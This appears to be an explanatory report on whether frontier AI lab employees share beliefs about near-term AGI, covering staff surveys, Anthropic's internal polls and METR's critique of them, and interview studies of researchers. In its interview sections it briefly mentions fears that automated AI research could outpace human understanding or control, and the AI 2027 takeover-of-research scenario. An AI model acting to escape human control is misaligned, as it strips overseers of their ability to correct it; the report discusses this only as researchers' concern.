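# What employees of frontier AI labs believe about near-term AGI, and how they work

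## The companies, their employees and the kinds of evidence about them

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Outsiders often describe frontier labs as places where everyone expects AGI within a few years and works almost without rest, and they usually suggest that the belief drives the long hours. These claims cover thousands of people, and each could be true of one employee and false of another. This report is about whether employees of these labs share one belief about AGI and one way of working.

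### The companies and their staff

The term "frontier AI lab" usually covers five companies: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. The interview study *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) uses the same list. It treats "frontier lab" and "frontier AI company" as synonyms because the companies often call themselves labs. The word "lab" can mislead, because these companies employ salespeople, lawyers and recruiters as well as scientists.

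Anthropic has the most reliable headcount. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), an article on the document the company filed before selling shares to the public, reports that it had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. Fortune (2025) put the staff at about 2,300 in December 2025 and around 500 in late 2023. At least 3,000 of the 5,300, or 57 percent, had therefore worked there for less than ten months, and the share is higher if any of the earlier staff had left. An account of Anthropic's culture from late 2023 describes a company less than a tenth of its September 2026 size.

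OpenAI's headcount is less certain. *OpenAI*, an organisation chart by Palazzolo and Muppidi on the news site The Information, gave more than 3,000 employees in November 2025. Tetley (2026) gave about 4,500 by March 2026, with a plan to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. Both numbers came from the Financial Times, which cited two unnamed people. Palazzolo's July 2026 update of the chart still gave roughly 4,500. Since OpenAI planned to hire thousands of people that year, the unchanged number is probably out of date and not a sign that hiring had stopped. The true count for late 2026 may be anywhere from about 4,500 to about 8,000.

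Google DeepMind's and Meta's AI staff are harder to count because each group belongs to a far larger company, and the total depends on which teams one includes. Comparable dated counts are missing for both, and for xAI, so when some number of employees sign or say something, a reader can estimate what share of the staff they represent only for OpenAI and Anthropic.

Most jobs at these companies fall into a few groups. Researchers devise and test new ways of training models, and engineers write the software and keep the training runs going. Safety staff look for dangerous behaviour in the models and for ways to prevent it. Policy staff deal with governments and work out the company's positions on regulation. Product teams turn a model into something people can use, sales staff sell it to businesses, and operations staff handle recruiting, finance and legal work. OpenAI's hiring plan for 2026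 spanned product development, engineering, research and sales. It also included "technical ambassadorship", the term in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* (2026) for specialists who help business customers get more out of the company's tools.

Job titles do not always show which of these families someone belongs to. OpenAI and Anthropic both use "Member of Technical Staff" for people who do research, engineering or some of each. Seniority does not reliably show what someone does all day either. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, spends most of his time writing code, according to Palazzolo. The mix of jobs still matters here, because a researcher who tests unreleased models every day and an account manager who sells an older model to banks have different grounds for an opinion about AGI, and different deadlines. The headcounts above and the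 phrase "people at the labs" include both without distinguishing between them.

### What it means to think AGI is near

In the rest of this report, AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Other definitions differ on how much intellectual work the AI must be able to do, whether it must also handle physical tasks, and whether it must work without supervision. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. Two employees can therefore agree about what AI will be able to do in 2030 but disagree about whether to call it AGI.

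Many people at the labs talk less about AGI than about the automation of AI research, meaning AI systems that do the work of the researchers who develop AI. Views on when this milestone will arrive also depend heavily on how it is defined. Field and colleagues asked their interviewees to think of systems "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models", a broad wording they chose to avoid leading people towards one particular scenario. They borrowed the concept from another writer, Eth, who set a much higher bar by requiring AI that could substitute for any remote research and development worker at a leading AI company. Someone could consistently believe that AI passed the lower bar some time ago and is ten years away from the higher one. Field and colleagues also distinguished this milestone from an "intelligence explosion", in which each AI system builds a better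 successor faster than the last one did, until the process no longer needs people.

A timeline is a person's set of probabilities for when a milestone will arrive. Suppose an engineer gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 50 percent by the end of 2033 and 75 percent by the end of 2045, leaving 25 percent for later or never. The engineer's median timeline is 2033, the year by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. A colleague who gives 30 percent by the end of 2028 and 50 percent by the end of 2033 has the same median, but thinks AGI is three times as likely to arrive by the end of 2028. That 30 percent may matter more than the median in deciding how to spend the next couple of years.

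Group medians also need care, because they don't show how much the members disagree. If five colleagues have median timelines of 2027, 2028, 2035, 2060 and 2090, the median of the group is 2035, although nobody else in it is within five years of that date. A single year for "what OpenAI staff think" could come from a similarly wide range of views.

Someone can believe that AGI is near, that it is dangerous, or that their own company will build it without believing the other two, though people also tend to confuse these beliefs. A product manager may expect AGI in three years and look forward to it. A safety researcher may think AGI is thirty years away but start work now because they consider it the most dangerous technology anyone has tried to build. An engineer may be sure that AGI is close and that a competitor will build it first.

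Official language makes the three beliefs harder to separate. Anthropic's share-sale filing, as Nolan describes it, sets a coming "age of miracles" beside warnings of "existential risks to society". This is the company's public position, but the filing gives no date and doesn't show how many of the 5,300 employees would describe their own views that way. Separating the beliefs also matters for explaining working hours. If belief does make people work longer, it might be the belief that time is short, that the stakes are terrible, or that their own team could be the one to succeed, and each would motivate different people.

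### Where the evidence comes from

What the public knows about these matters comes from six kinds of source, and they fail in different ways.

In an outside survey, researchers ask many people the same questions, so the answers can be counted. But many recipients never reply, and nobody knows how they would have answered. When researchers sample the whole field, even a large survey may include only a few lab employees.

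Research interviewers can ask what someone means by AGI and why they expect it, and can follow up when the answer is vague. But they talk to few people and seldom choose them at random. Field and colleagues, for example, who describe their method in detail, invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. They found seven of the 25 by searching published papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and eight through conference workshops. The other ten came through professional contacts and snowball sampling, in which participants suggest other people. Snowball sampling easily produces a group of friends who agree with one another, so Field and colleagues asked for names of people who might have a different angle or disagree.

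Only seven of the 25 participants worked at a frontier company at the time, and four more had done so earlier. All eleven were research scientists, so the study includes no engineers, policy staff or salespeople from the labs. It is well suited to showing which arguments lab scientists find convincing, but it cannot show what share of lab employees hold a given view. Earlier interview studies of the same subject were smaller, with eight and five participants.

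A company can also poll its own staff, including people no outsider could reach, about models that nobody outside the company has seen. But the employer writes the questions, decides whom to ask and chooses which results to publish. Some employees may also give the answer they think a manager wants.

Petitions name people who support a view, which is valuable evidence when signing could annoy an employer. But *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July petition by employees of AI companies, some of them outside the five, does not show whether employees who didn't sign it disagreed, agreed but kept quiet, or never saw it. People also sign a petition as a whole, though they may care about only one sentence, and a signature gives no probability or date for AGI.

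Press reports with anonymous sources can reveal what employees would not say under their own names, but readers cannot judge who the sources are, how much they saw or what they wanted from the story. Internal documents partly address this. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, used messages that OpenAI staff had posted on Slack, the workplace chat service. People write such messages for colleagues, so they are less likely to be performing for outsiders. But someone chose which messages to pass on, and journalists tend to report disputes rather than routine work.

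First-hand accounts, such as memoirs, blog posts and open letters, offer the most detail about daily life. Each comes from one part of a large company, and often from someone who has left it, sometimes on bad terms. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just fired, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at the company. They describe a workplace where staff could disagree openly and raise safety concerns, and they fear that the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI defended the firings, alleging a "breach of trust" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). The three know the company well but also have a case to make. Readers can use their account without settling the dispute, but should give more weight to details that don't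 support their case.

Tomek Korbak had worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI. Jasmine Wang had led a team at the British government's AI security institute, and Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. When people arrive with views they formed elsewhere, a difference between two labs may have more to do with whom each one hired than with either company's culture.

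### Selection effects and non-response

Several of these weaknesses come from selection effects, distortions that arise when the people observed joined, stayed, answered or spoke for reasons connected to what is being measured. The most familiar source is non-response, the failure of some people to answer a survey.

In an imaginary lab with 1,000 employees, 300 expect AGI within five years and 700 do not. A researcher sends all of them a questionnaire. The subject excites those who expect AGI soon, and 40 percent of them reply, which makes 120 answers. Only 10 percent of the others reply, which makes 70. Of the 190 replies, 63 percent come from people who expect AGI within five years, while the true figure for the lab is 30 percent. Even with honest answers and a clear question, the survey overstates the figure because the two groups replied at different rates.

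A larger survey would not help. With 10,000 employees and the same response patterns, the result would again be 63 percent, with a smaller margin of error. The margin of error accounts for chance in who is sampled, but not for differences between people who answer and people who do not.

A high response rate does help, as the same example shows. From the 190 replies, the researcher knows that at least 120 of the 1,000 employees expect AGI soon. Anywhere from none to all of the 810 who did not reply might agree, so the true share could be anything from 12 to 93 percent. If 900 people had replied and 270 of them expected AGI soon, the range would have been 27 to 37 percent. A percentage is therefore close to useless without the number of people asked and the number who answered.

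The direction of the error is often unclear. In the example, believers were keener to reply, but sceptics might be keener if they were tired of hearing that everyone at their company agrees. Surveys of working hours have the same problem. People who work the longest weeks may have no time for a questionnaire, or they may be the most eager to talk about their hours.

Selection also occurs when people decide where to work, before anyone asks about their beliefs. Nolan notes that many Anthropic employees joined for its safety mission, and the company warned investors in its filing that morale could fall and employees could leave if they came to feel it was not living up to its values. If people who worry about powerful AI apply to such a company and people who find the worry silly go elsewhere, its staff will hold unusual views from their first day. A survey could still accurately report that,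 say, 60 percent of them expect AGI soon, but it would be misleading to treat that figure as a sign that working at a lab changes people's minds, or as independent confirmation that AGI is near.

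## What surveys say about when lab employees expect AGI

Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of when the staff of a whole frontier lab expect AGI. The closest is a large survey Anthropic ran of its own employees in August 2026, but its main findings are about what AI will be able to do by 2030. There are also small polls of Anthropic staff, surveys at two organisations that are not frontier labs, and an expert panel that includes some lab employees.

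### Uncertainty and disagreement

A survey of AGI timelines can measure both how unsure each person is and how much people disagree, but published results often don't separate the two.

Two hypothetical teams of ten people at a lab answer a survey late in 2026. On the first team, everyone has a median timeline of 2032 but little confidence in it. Each person gives AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and a 75 percent chance by the end of 2045. On the second team, everyone is confident and gives even odds that AGI will arrive within a year of their own median, but the medians vary: 2028, 2029, 2030, 2031, 2032, 2032, 2035, 2038, 2042 and 2045.

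The median of the second team's answers is also 2032, so publishing only that number would make the teams look identical. Publishing the range of medians would show perfect agreement in the first team, which readers could easily mistake for confidence. Asking for the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 would reveal more, because everyone in the first team would say a little under 40 percent, while answers in the second would range from about 90 percent to almost zero.

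Statisticians can measure each part using variance, which describes how spread out a forecast or a set of estimates is. They average the variances of each person's own forecast, then calculate the variance of people's central estimates. The two figures add up to the total variance. In the second team, each person's own forecast has a variance of about 2 (in squared years), and the ten central dates have a variance of about 30, so disagreement makes up more than 90 percent of the total. In the first team, it makes up none.

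Real experts fall between these extremes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes 49 percent of the variation in its panel's forecasts to individual uncertainty and 51 percent to disagreement between people. The 339 experts answered questions on many subjects, from electricity use to mathematics tests, so the split is not specific to AGI. Still, it suggests that a typical expert's uncertainty is about as large as the disagreement among experts.

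### How wording changes the answer

In late 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, using two descriptions of full automation. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For machines being able to take over every occupation, the forecast did not reach 50 percent until 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, although they should be close, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks and machines that could do every task could also do every occupation.

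Both forecasts are now outdated because AI has advanced a great deal since 2023. The gap between them still matters when comparing surveys, because a difference of decades between two groups' answers may come from question wording alone.

The answer options can also affect a survey's result. Murphy and colleagues described a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario for AI progress by the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* objects that respondents had only these three options, which left no option for anyone who expected progress outside that range. The question also asked experts to predict which scenario the average panel member would pick in 2030, looking back. The 23 percent that the average expert gave the rapid scenario is therefore partly a forecast of other people's opinions.

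### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared what Anthropic employees and US adults expect of AI. By 2030, 91 percent of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery, compared with 39 percent of US adults. Over half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of US workers. According to a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 1,334 employees and 10,980 US adults answered mostly the same questions in August 2026. On average, staff thought AI could do the work that fills 75 percent of their working hours by 2030, while employed US adults said 28 percent.

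Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, so about a quarter of the company took part. If all 1,334 answered the question about a Nobel-level discovery, about 1,214 of them, or 23 percent of the company, said yes and about 120 said no. The share of all employees who would say yes could be between 23 and 98 percent, depending on the views of the other 4,000 or so.

Most of that range is implausible. For the true share to fall below half, no more than 36 percent of the employees who did not take part could expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, which would make them more sceptical than the American public. The exact figure of 91 percent is unreliable, but it is very likely that most Anthropic employees expect AI to have this capability by 2030.

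That falls some way short of expecting AGI, since a system might make a great discovery in chemistry and still be unable to run an accounts department for a month. The question about people's own jobs comes closer to AGI, but the answers depend on the job. A programmer and a nurse who agree about everything AI will be able to do in 2030 should still give different percentages, because so much of a nurse's work is physical. Anthropic employs many programmers, so part of the gap between its staff and other US workers reflects their occupations. Anthropic's staff also disagreed somewhat among themselves, with a large minority expecting AI to be able to do less than 80 percent of their work.

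Employees and the public held similar views of what AI can do now, according to the Korean summary. Sacher and colleagues found that both groups also drew much the same connection between AI doing more of their own work and higher unemployment. The groups mainly differed over how fast AI will improve and how much time it saves. When the researchers fed each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median employee's answers implied US economic growth of 17.1 percent in 2030, compared with 5.4 percent for the median US adult's. The model produced these growth rates, and respondents did not have to say whether they believed them.

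### Staff surveys at Conjecture and METR

Two smaller organisations, neither of them a frontier lab, have produced figures on when their staff expect AGI itself. Conjecture is an AI safety company that started in London. METR is a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, often at the request of the companies that build them.

Conjecture (2023) polled its employees in April 2023 and received 23 responses, 18 of which included a date for AGI. The survey used the definition of AGI from Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts. Individual medians ranged from 2027 to 2035, and most were either 2030 or 2035. Conjecture warned that the Metaculus community's forecast at the time, 2031, had probably influenced the answers.

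Conjecture also asked employees for the years by which they saw a 25 percent and a 75 percent chance of AGI, which few staff surveys do. Everyone gave AGI at least a 25 percent chance by 2030. The 75 percent dates ranged from 2029 to 2300, a spread of 271 years, with a median of 2039. Employees disagreed far less about the 50 percent date, where their answers were at most eight years apart.

The evidence from METR is thinner. Nikola Jurkovic, then an intern there, polled staff and reported that more than half had median AGI timelines before the end of 2030. When a reader asked about the whole staff, Jurkovic's best guess was that around 80 percent had medians before 2030, though the method "wasn't super robust". Jurkovic defined AGI as AI that could automate 95 percent of the fully remote jobs that existed in 2023. Another reader objected that people disagree about how demanding remote jobs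 are, so two people with the same view of AI could give different dates. The estimate also doesn't show how far before or after 2030 people's medians fell.

Both organisations attract people who were already worried about powerful AI. At Conjecture, the median respondent gave a 70 percent chance that people would fail to control AI, leading to human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Neither staff should be treated as representative of the engineers and salespeople at OpenAI or Google.

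### Whether Claude could replace a junior researcher

Anthropic has also asked small groups of employees a narrower question, whether its newest model could do the job of an entry-level researcher or engineer. Its safety policy requires it to judge when AI can automate the company's research, and it used the polls as evidence. It publishes results in risk reports and in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, already included an internal survey on model use.

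In February 2026, Anthropic polled 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6. The most important question was whether the model could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it. Five gave an answer other than "unlikely", which the form defined as a chance below 50 percent. Anthropic then messaged those five directly to clarify their answers, and concluded that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. It said the five had been judging a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

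METR (2026), which reviewed the risk report, objected that one of the five had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted this as a negative answer. An updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* gives the corrected result: after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50 percent and one had not directly answered.

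METR also criticised the poll's design. The lowest answer on the form was a chance below 50 percent, so an employee who thought the chance was 45 percent had to tick the same box as one who thought it was 1 percent. The form began with a statement to staff that Anthropic would use the answers to decide whether the model belonged in a higher risk category, and the table containing the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought both might nudge people towards low answers.

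Anthropic also followed up only with the people whose answers implied a more capable model, so the conversations could reduce the number of high answers but not increase it. If one of the other eleven had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, though it had received only summaries of the conversations. METR agreed with Anthropic that the model posed very little risk of this kind, but mainly because of other evidence.

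In April 2026 Anthropic published a similar poll of 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it a 50 percent chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation, as they had in February, but it did not hold one this time. Staff said the model was weak at managing ambiguous tasks over a week, understanding the organisation's priorities and checking its own work.

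Employees' first answers hardly changed between the two surveys, although Anthropic described the newer model's gains in ability as above its earlier trend. Before any clarifying conversations, the figures were five of 16 (31 percent) and, two months later, five of 18 (28 percent), assuming that the one and the four in April were different people. The published conclusions went from none of 16 to five of 18, but most of that change comes from the follow-up conversations. The groups were also too small to detect anything but a very large shift. Even if Anthropic had picked the 18 at random, five positive answers would be compatible with a true share between about 10 and 53 percent.

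In a larger poll about Mythos Preview in March 2026, 130 Anthropic employees estimated how much the model had increased their output. The median answer was fourfold, The Decoder reported, though Anthropic believed the real increase was somewhat smaller. Enthusiasm for a tool is poor evidence about timelines. An employee can say, without contradiction, that a model has quadrupled their output but could not do a junior colleague's job, because the employee still chooses the tasks and catches the mistakes.

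Anthropic changed its approach when it assessed Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. It relied on day-to-day use of the model and internal measures of research speed, and reported no poll on replacing junior staff. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, used the same kinds of evidence. Both times, the company concluded that the model did "not seem close" to substituting for its research staff, especially senior staff. Ending the poll removed one of the few public signs of how opinion inside the company was divided.

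### How experts and AI safety leaders compare

Murphy and colleagues describe a Forecasting Research Institute panel that includes key technical staff at frontier AI companies, along with highly cited scientists, economists and policy specialists. They compared computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy, and found small differences that were rarely statistically significant. No group consisted only of frontier lab staff, so the comparison cannot show whether their timelines differ from other people's, but it suggests that working in industry does not by itself give someone a very different timeline. The panel as a whole expected much slower progress than the heads of the labs, who have publicly predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

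The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026 and published the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It also had to be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour, so a system that a lab used only internally would not count.

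The headline result, a median of 2050, came from the second part of a two-part question. Experts first gave the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. The median answer was 80 percent. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming that it did. The median expert gave a 25 percent chance that it would happen by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065.

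Someone with exactly those views would have a median timeline later than 2050, because they would also see a 20 percent chance of no agreement this century. For their overall chance to reach 50 percent, their chance assuming agreement before 2100 would have to reach 62.5 percent, since 80 percent of 62.5 is 50. That would happen about halfway between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057. On the same assumption, superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, gave 2047, slightly earlier than the experts.

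People who lead work on AI safety expect AGI much sooner. In February 2026, 59 people answered a questionnaire before a meeting for leaders and prominent thinkers in the field, and agreed to have their answers published. AGI here meant AI that could fully automate more than 90 percent of the roles in the 2025 economy, even if no one had deployed it. The median year by which they gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving was 2033. Half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and the full range was 2027 to 2045. Twenty-two percent thought AGI was at least as likely as not by 2030, and 73 percent thought so by 2035.

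Different definitions can't easily explain why these dates are so much earlier than the panel's. The safety leaders had to include physical jobs, and some said they would give earlier dates if the question covered only computer work. But the panel's definition required AI to outperform very good professionals, and most of the panel to agree that it had. Much of the gap probably comes from who answered, because someone who expects AGI in 2090 has little reason to build a career around its dangers.

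People who made forecasts about AI in 2025 gave a still earlier date, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Half of them expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 had given 2047 for the same milestone. About three quarters of the forecasters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years of it or less. Because the milestone was the same, the 17-year gap comes mostly from who answered and when.

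Frontier lab employees could have expectations similar to those of any of these groups. A research team with many young machine learning specialists might agree with Epoch AI's forecasters, while a policy team that recruited from government might be closer to the panel.

### How expectations moved during 2025 and 2026

Forecasts about AI can go out of date within months. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how well the best model would do on a test of hard programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, matching the median forecast for the end of 2030. The test was small, and one reader of the report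 pointed out that this score meant solving five problems out of 15.

AI also nearly reached one of the panel's year-end forecasts before the survey closed. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete, based on how long they would take a human expert. When the survey opened in April 2026, the best model could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 80 percent reliability. The median expert predicted that this would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview.

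People's broader expectations changed less than these results might suggest. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most participants changed their answer by a point or less, but 15 percent moved up by more than a point and 11 percent moved down by more than a point.

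No published survey has followed the same lab employees through this period. Any that did would need to date their answers, because a forecast can change while the underlying view of AI stays the same. For example, an engineer might give AGI a 15 percent chance of arriving in each year that begins without it. At the start of 2025, that implies a 62 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2030 and a median arrival year of 2029. If AGI still has not arrived at the start of 2027, the same belief implies a 48 percent chance by the end of 2030 and a median of 2031. At METR, this engineer would have counted in 2025, but not in 2027, among the staff with medians before 2030.

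## What interviews say about beliefs inside and outside the labs

Two people who give different dates for AGI may disagree about computing power or about where good research ideas come from. Surveys seldom show which, but interviewers can ask. In a study published in March 2026, Field and colleagues put the same questions to 25 people inside and outside the frontier labs. These were seven current and four former lab researchers, nine academics (three professors, a postdoctoral fellow and five PhD students), two scientists at big technology companies, a start-up founder and two people at nonprofits.

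The interviewers worked from 14 core questions. They first asked how AI would speed up AI research, whether the participant expected an intelligence explosion, and what would signal that one was coming. They then asked what companies would do with AI that could do research and whether the participant's colleagues talked about the subject. The last questions covered risks and how governments or companies should respond.

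The interviewers asked about the route to automated AI research and what might block it. They didn't ask for dates, so the answers don't translate into timelines. They also asked whether participants had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, and described it to those who hadn't. That gave everyone something concrete to discuss, but it may have steered the conversation towards one dramatic version of events.

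### Sorting the answers

The first author read the transcripts, tagged recurring ideas and grouped the tags into themes. Social scientists call this inductive coding, because the categories come from the transcripts rather than a list drawn up beforehand. Nobody else coded the transcripts, so there is no measure of how often a second reader would have agreed.

Field and colleagues used Anthropic's model Claude to classify participants for the charts comparing groups. They gave it one anonymised transcript at a time and instructed it to place the participant in a category, supply supporting quotations and mark unclear cases. The sample prompt they published also included the type of organisation the participant worked for. This is a weakness in a study whose main finding is a difference between organisations, because that information could have biased Claude towards classifying a professor's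 vague answer as sceptical. Removing it from the prompt would have only partly solved the problem, since people often reveal where they work as they talk.

Some of the published counts don't match. In one passage, two participants clearly dismiss the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but in another, all but one accept that it could. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies to increasingly reserve their best research models for internal or government use. In the results, only ten of the 20 people with clear answers expected companies to keep such models internal, and six more gave mixed answers. These mismatches don't undermine the broad pattern, but a difference of one or two people between groups means little.

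### Where the groups agreed and split

Participants largely agreed about the order of events. Seventeen described roughly the same sequence, in which AI becomes a very good programming tool, then handles parts of a research project under human direction, and eventually runs the whole project. They disagreed about whether today's methods are enough to reach the last stage.

*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that 12 of the 21 interviewees who clearly answered expected existing trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. Most current lab researchers saw a clear path to that point through steady improvement. Academics' views varied, and several expected major obstacles. Former lab researchers had mixed views, and most participants from nonprofits and other companies expected obstacles.

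Much of the disagreement was about research ideas. Fifteen participants, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished thinking of a good experiment from carrying it out, and they often expected the thinking to be harder to automate. AI systems get plenty of feedback to learn from when they write code, because a program either runs or fails, but it may take years to find out whether a research idea is good, and even veteran scientists are bad at predicting which ones will succeed. Sceptics concluded that AI needs a breakthrough in something like memory or creativity. Field describes the dispute as being over whether groundbreaking ideas differ in degree or in kind from what models already produce. Two participants thought that having ideas was the easy part and that AI would struggle to discard the bad ones.

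Some interviewees' views differed from those typical of their workplace. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, given enough computing power to search through the many choices involved in training a model. A PhD student doubted that current language models could come up with a paradigm-shifting idea, but expected AI to find, within a year or two, much more efficient ways to do pre-training, the first stage of building a language model.

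The researchers at frontier labs also differed over where automating AI research would lead. One defended the word "singularity" and planned around METR's measurements of task length. This participant assumed that the length doubled every four months and that AI might be five doublings away from 40-hour tasks, which would take 20 months, until roughly the spring of 2027. Another objected to the "all or nothing view" of self-improving AI, expected gradual change and compared the effect to an increase in the labour supply. A third thought AI research might become automated and turn out to be "not that big of a deal". Only the first sounds much like the usual picture outsiders have of a lab employee.

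The groups were closer together on risk. Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so at least four of the nine academics must have done so. The most common worry, in 18 transcripts, was that automated AI research would amplify every other danger from AI. In 17, participants feared that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it.

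Yet 16 participants expressed doubts about explosive growth at some point in the conversation. At least 11 people must therefore have treated the process as urgent without being sure it would happen. At least two of the 16 doubters were current or former lab researchers, because the other groups contained only 14 people.

### What people can say at work

Every current lab researcher in the study reported regular discussions at work about AI improving itself. One was impressed that the company's leaders knew about the worries and raised them without prompting. Another said these conversations were "encouraged by the top" and happened even among people who were "not believers in AGI".

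That last remark comes from one person and doesn't show how many unbelievers there are. But it does distinguish between whether an idea is respectable to discuss at a lab and whether people there believe it, which outsiders tend to confuse. A visitor who overheard a lunch conversation about recursive self-improvement would learn that the subject was acceptable there, but not what everyone at the table thought of it.

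Participants also generally said that their colleagues shared their views, so Field and colleagues suggest that individual answers may reflect the position of a whole institution. This seems too strong, because people know their own team best, and a researcher in a company of several thousand may never have discussed AGI with anyone in sales. Employees who find self-improving AI far-fetched may also prefer to stay quiet if leaders encourage talk of it.

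Academics described the opposite pressure. One PhD student doubted that most AI researchers thought about the problem at all. Another academic said that anyone who raised the possibility of an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor called scepticism "a cultural thing in academia", where a person who doesn't criticise seems not to know enough. That professor was less sceptical than the norm would suggest, and saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work.

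Scepticism outside the labs also has better grounds than etiquette. AI researchers have a long record of failed promises, and peer review exists to find holes in arguments. Inside the labs, believers are more likely to apply for jobs, and companies gain from bold forecasts. If both workplaces reward people for voicing the local view, the two groups probably differ less in what they privately believe than in what they say. Field and colleagues promised interviewees anonymity, which should have reduced this problem, though habits of speech can persist in a recorded interview.

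Some of the gap may be geographical. A professor from China said people there thought an intelligence explosion was years away, and that Chinese AI companies mostly wanted to build useful products and make money. A PhD student contrasted European attitudes with Silicon Valley's "completely different mindset". The table of participants lists employers by type but not location, so readers cannot separate the effect of working at a lab from the effect of living near San Francisco. The academic norm may also be loosening. Field notes that ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, hosted a workshop on recursive self-improvement in 2026.

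### Who agreed to talk

About 14 percent of the people Field and colleagues invited took part. If many of the other 157 found the topic silly, the study is missing the people who would have disagreed most.

Recruitment affected the two main groups differently. Academics found by searching for papers or workshops on self-improving AI have already thought about the idea more than most professors, whatever they concluded. The difference in attention between labs and universities could therefore be larger than it appears in the interviews.

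Field and colleagues also drew on professional contacts from MATS, which trains people for AI safety research and funded the study. People with ties to MATS probably worry more than average about dangerous AI, so the proportion of researchers overall who share the concern may be lower than 20 in 25.

The small number of lab researchers is a bigger limit. Even if Field and colleagues had picked the seven at random and all seven had seen a clear path to automated AI research, the true share of lab researchers who saw one could have been as low as about 59 percent. The seven also worked at more than one company, and the participant table does not name the companies. The researcher who expected a singularity and the one who expected gradual change may work at the same lab or at rival labs, so the study cannot show how much opinions vary within any one lab.

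Its answers also date from the late summer of 2025. Several participants had said they would change their minds if they saw AI do research by itself, such as training a model. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has since built a system in which an AI agent repeatedly edits training code, trains a model, and keeps or discards the change. Field describes this and other advances but reports no second round of interviews.

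### Two earlier interview studies

For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for an hour each. Three worked, or had recently worked, at large industry labs. The rest were two people in open-source projects, two graduate students and one employee of a start-up. Owen asked what their daily work involved, how much of it AI would take over within five years, and what an AI system would have to do in a test to convince them.

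The eight agreed that AI would automate coding and debugging before it automated choosing hypotheses or interpreting results, but they disagreed about the pace. Two expected AI agents to write the code and run the experiments from a plain-language description. By their own account of how they spent their time, this could cover half of their work or more. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. The remaining two expected only a modest effect on research, and one participant called a 20 to 50 percent gain in their own productivity an extremely optimistic upper limit.

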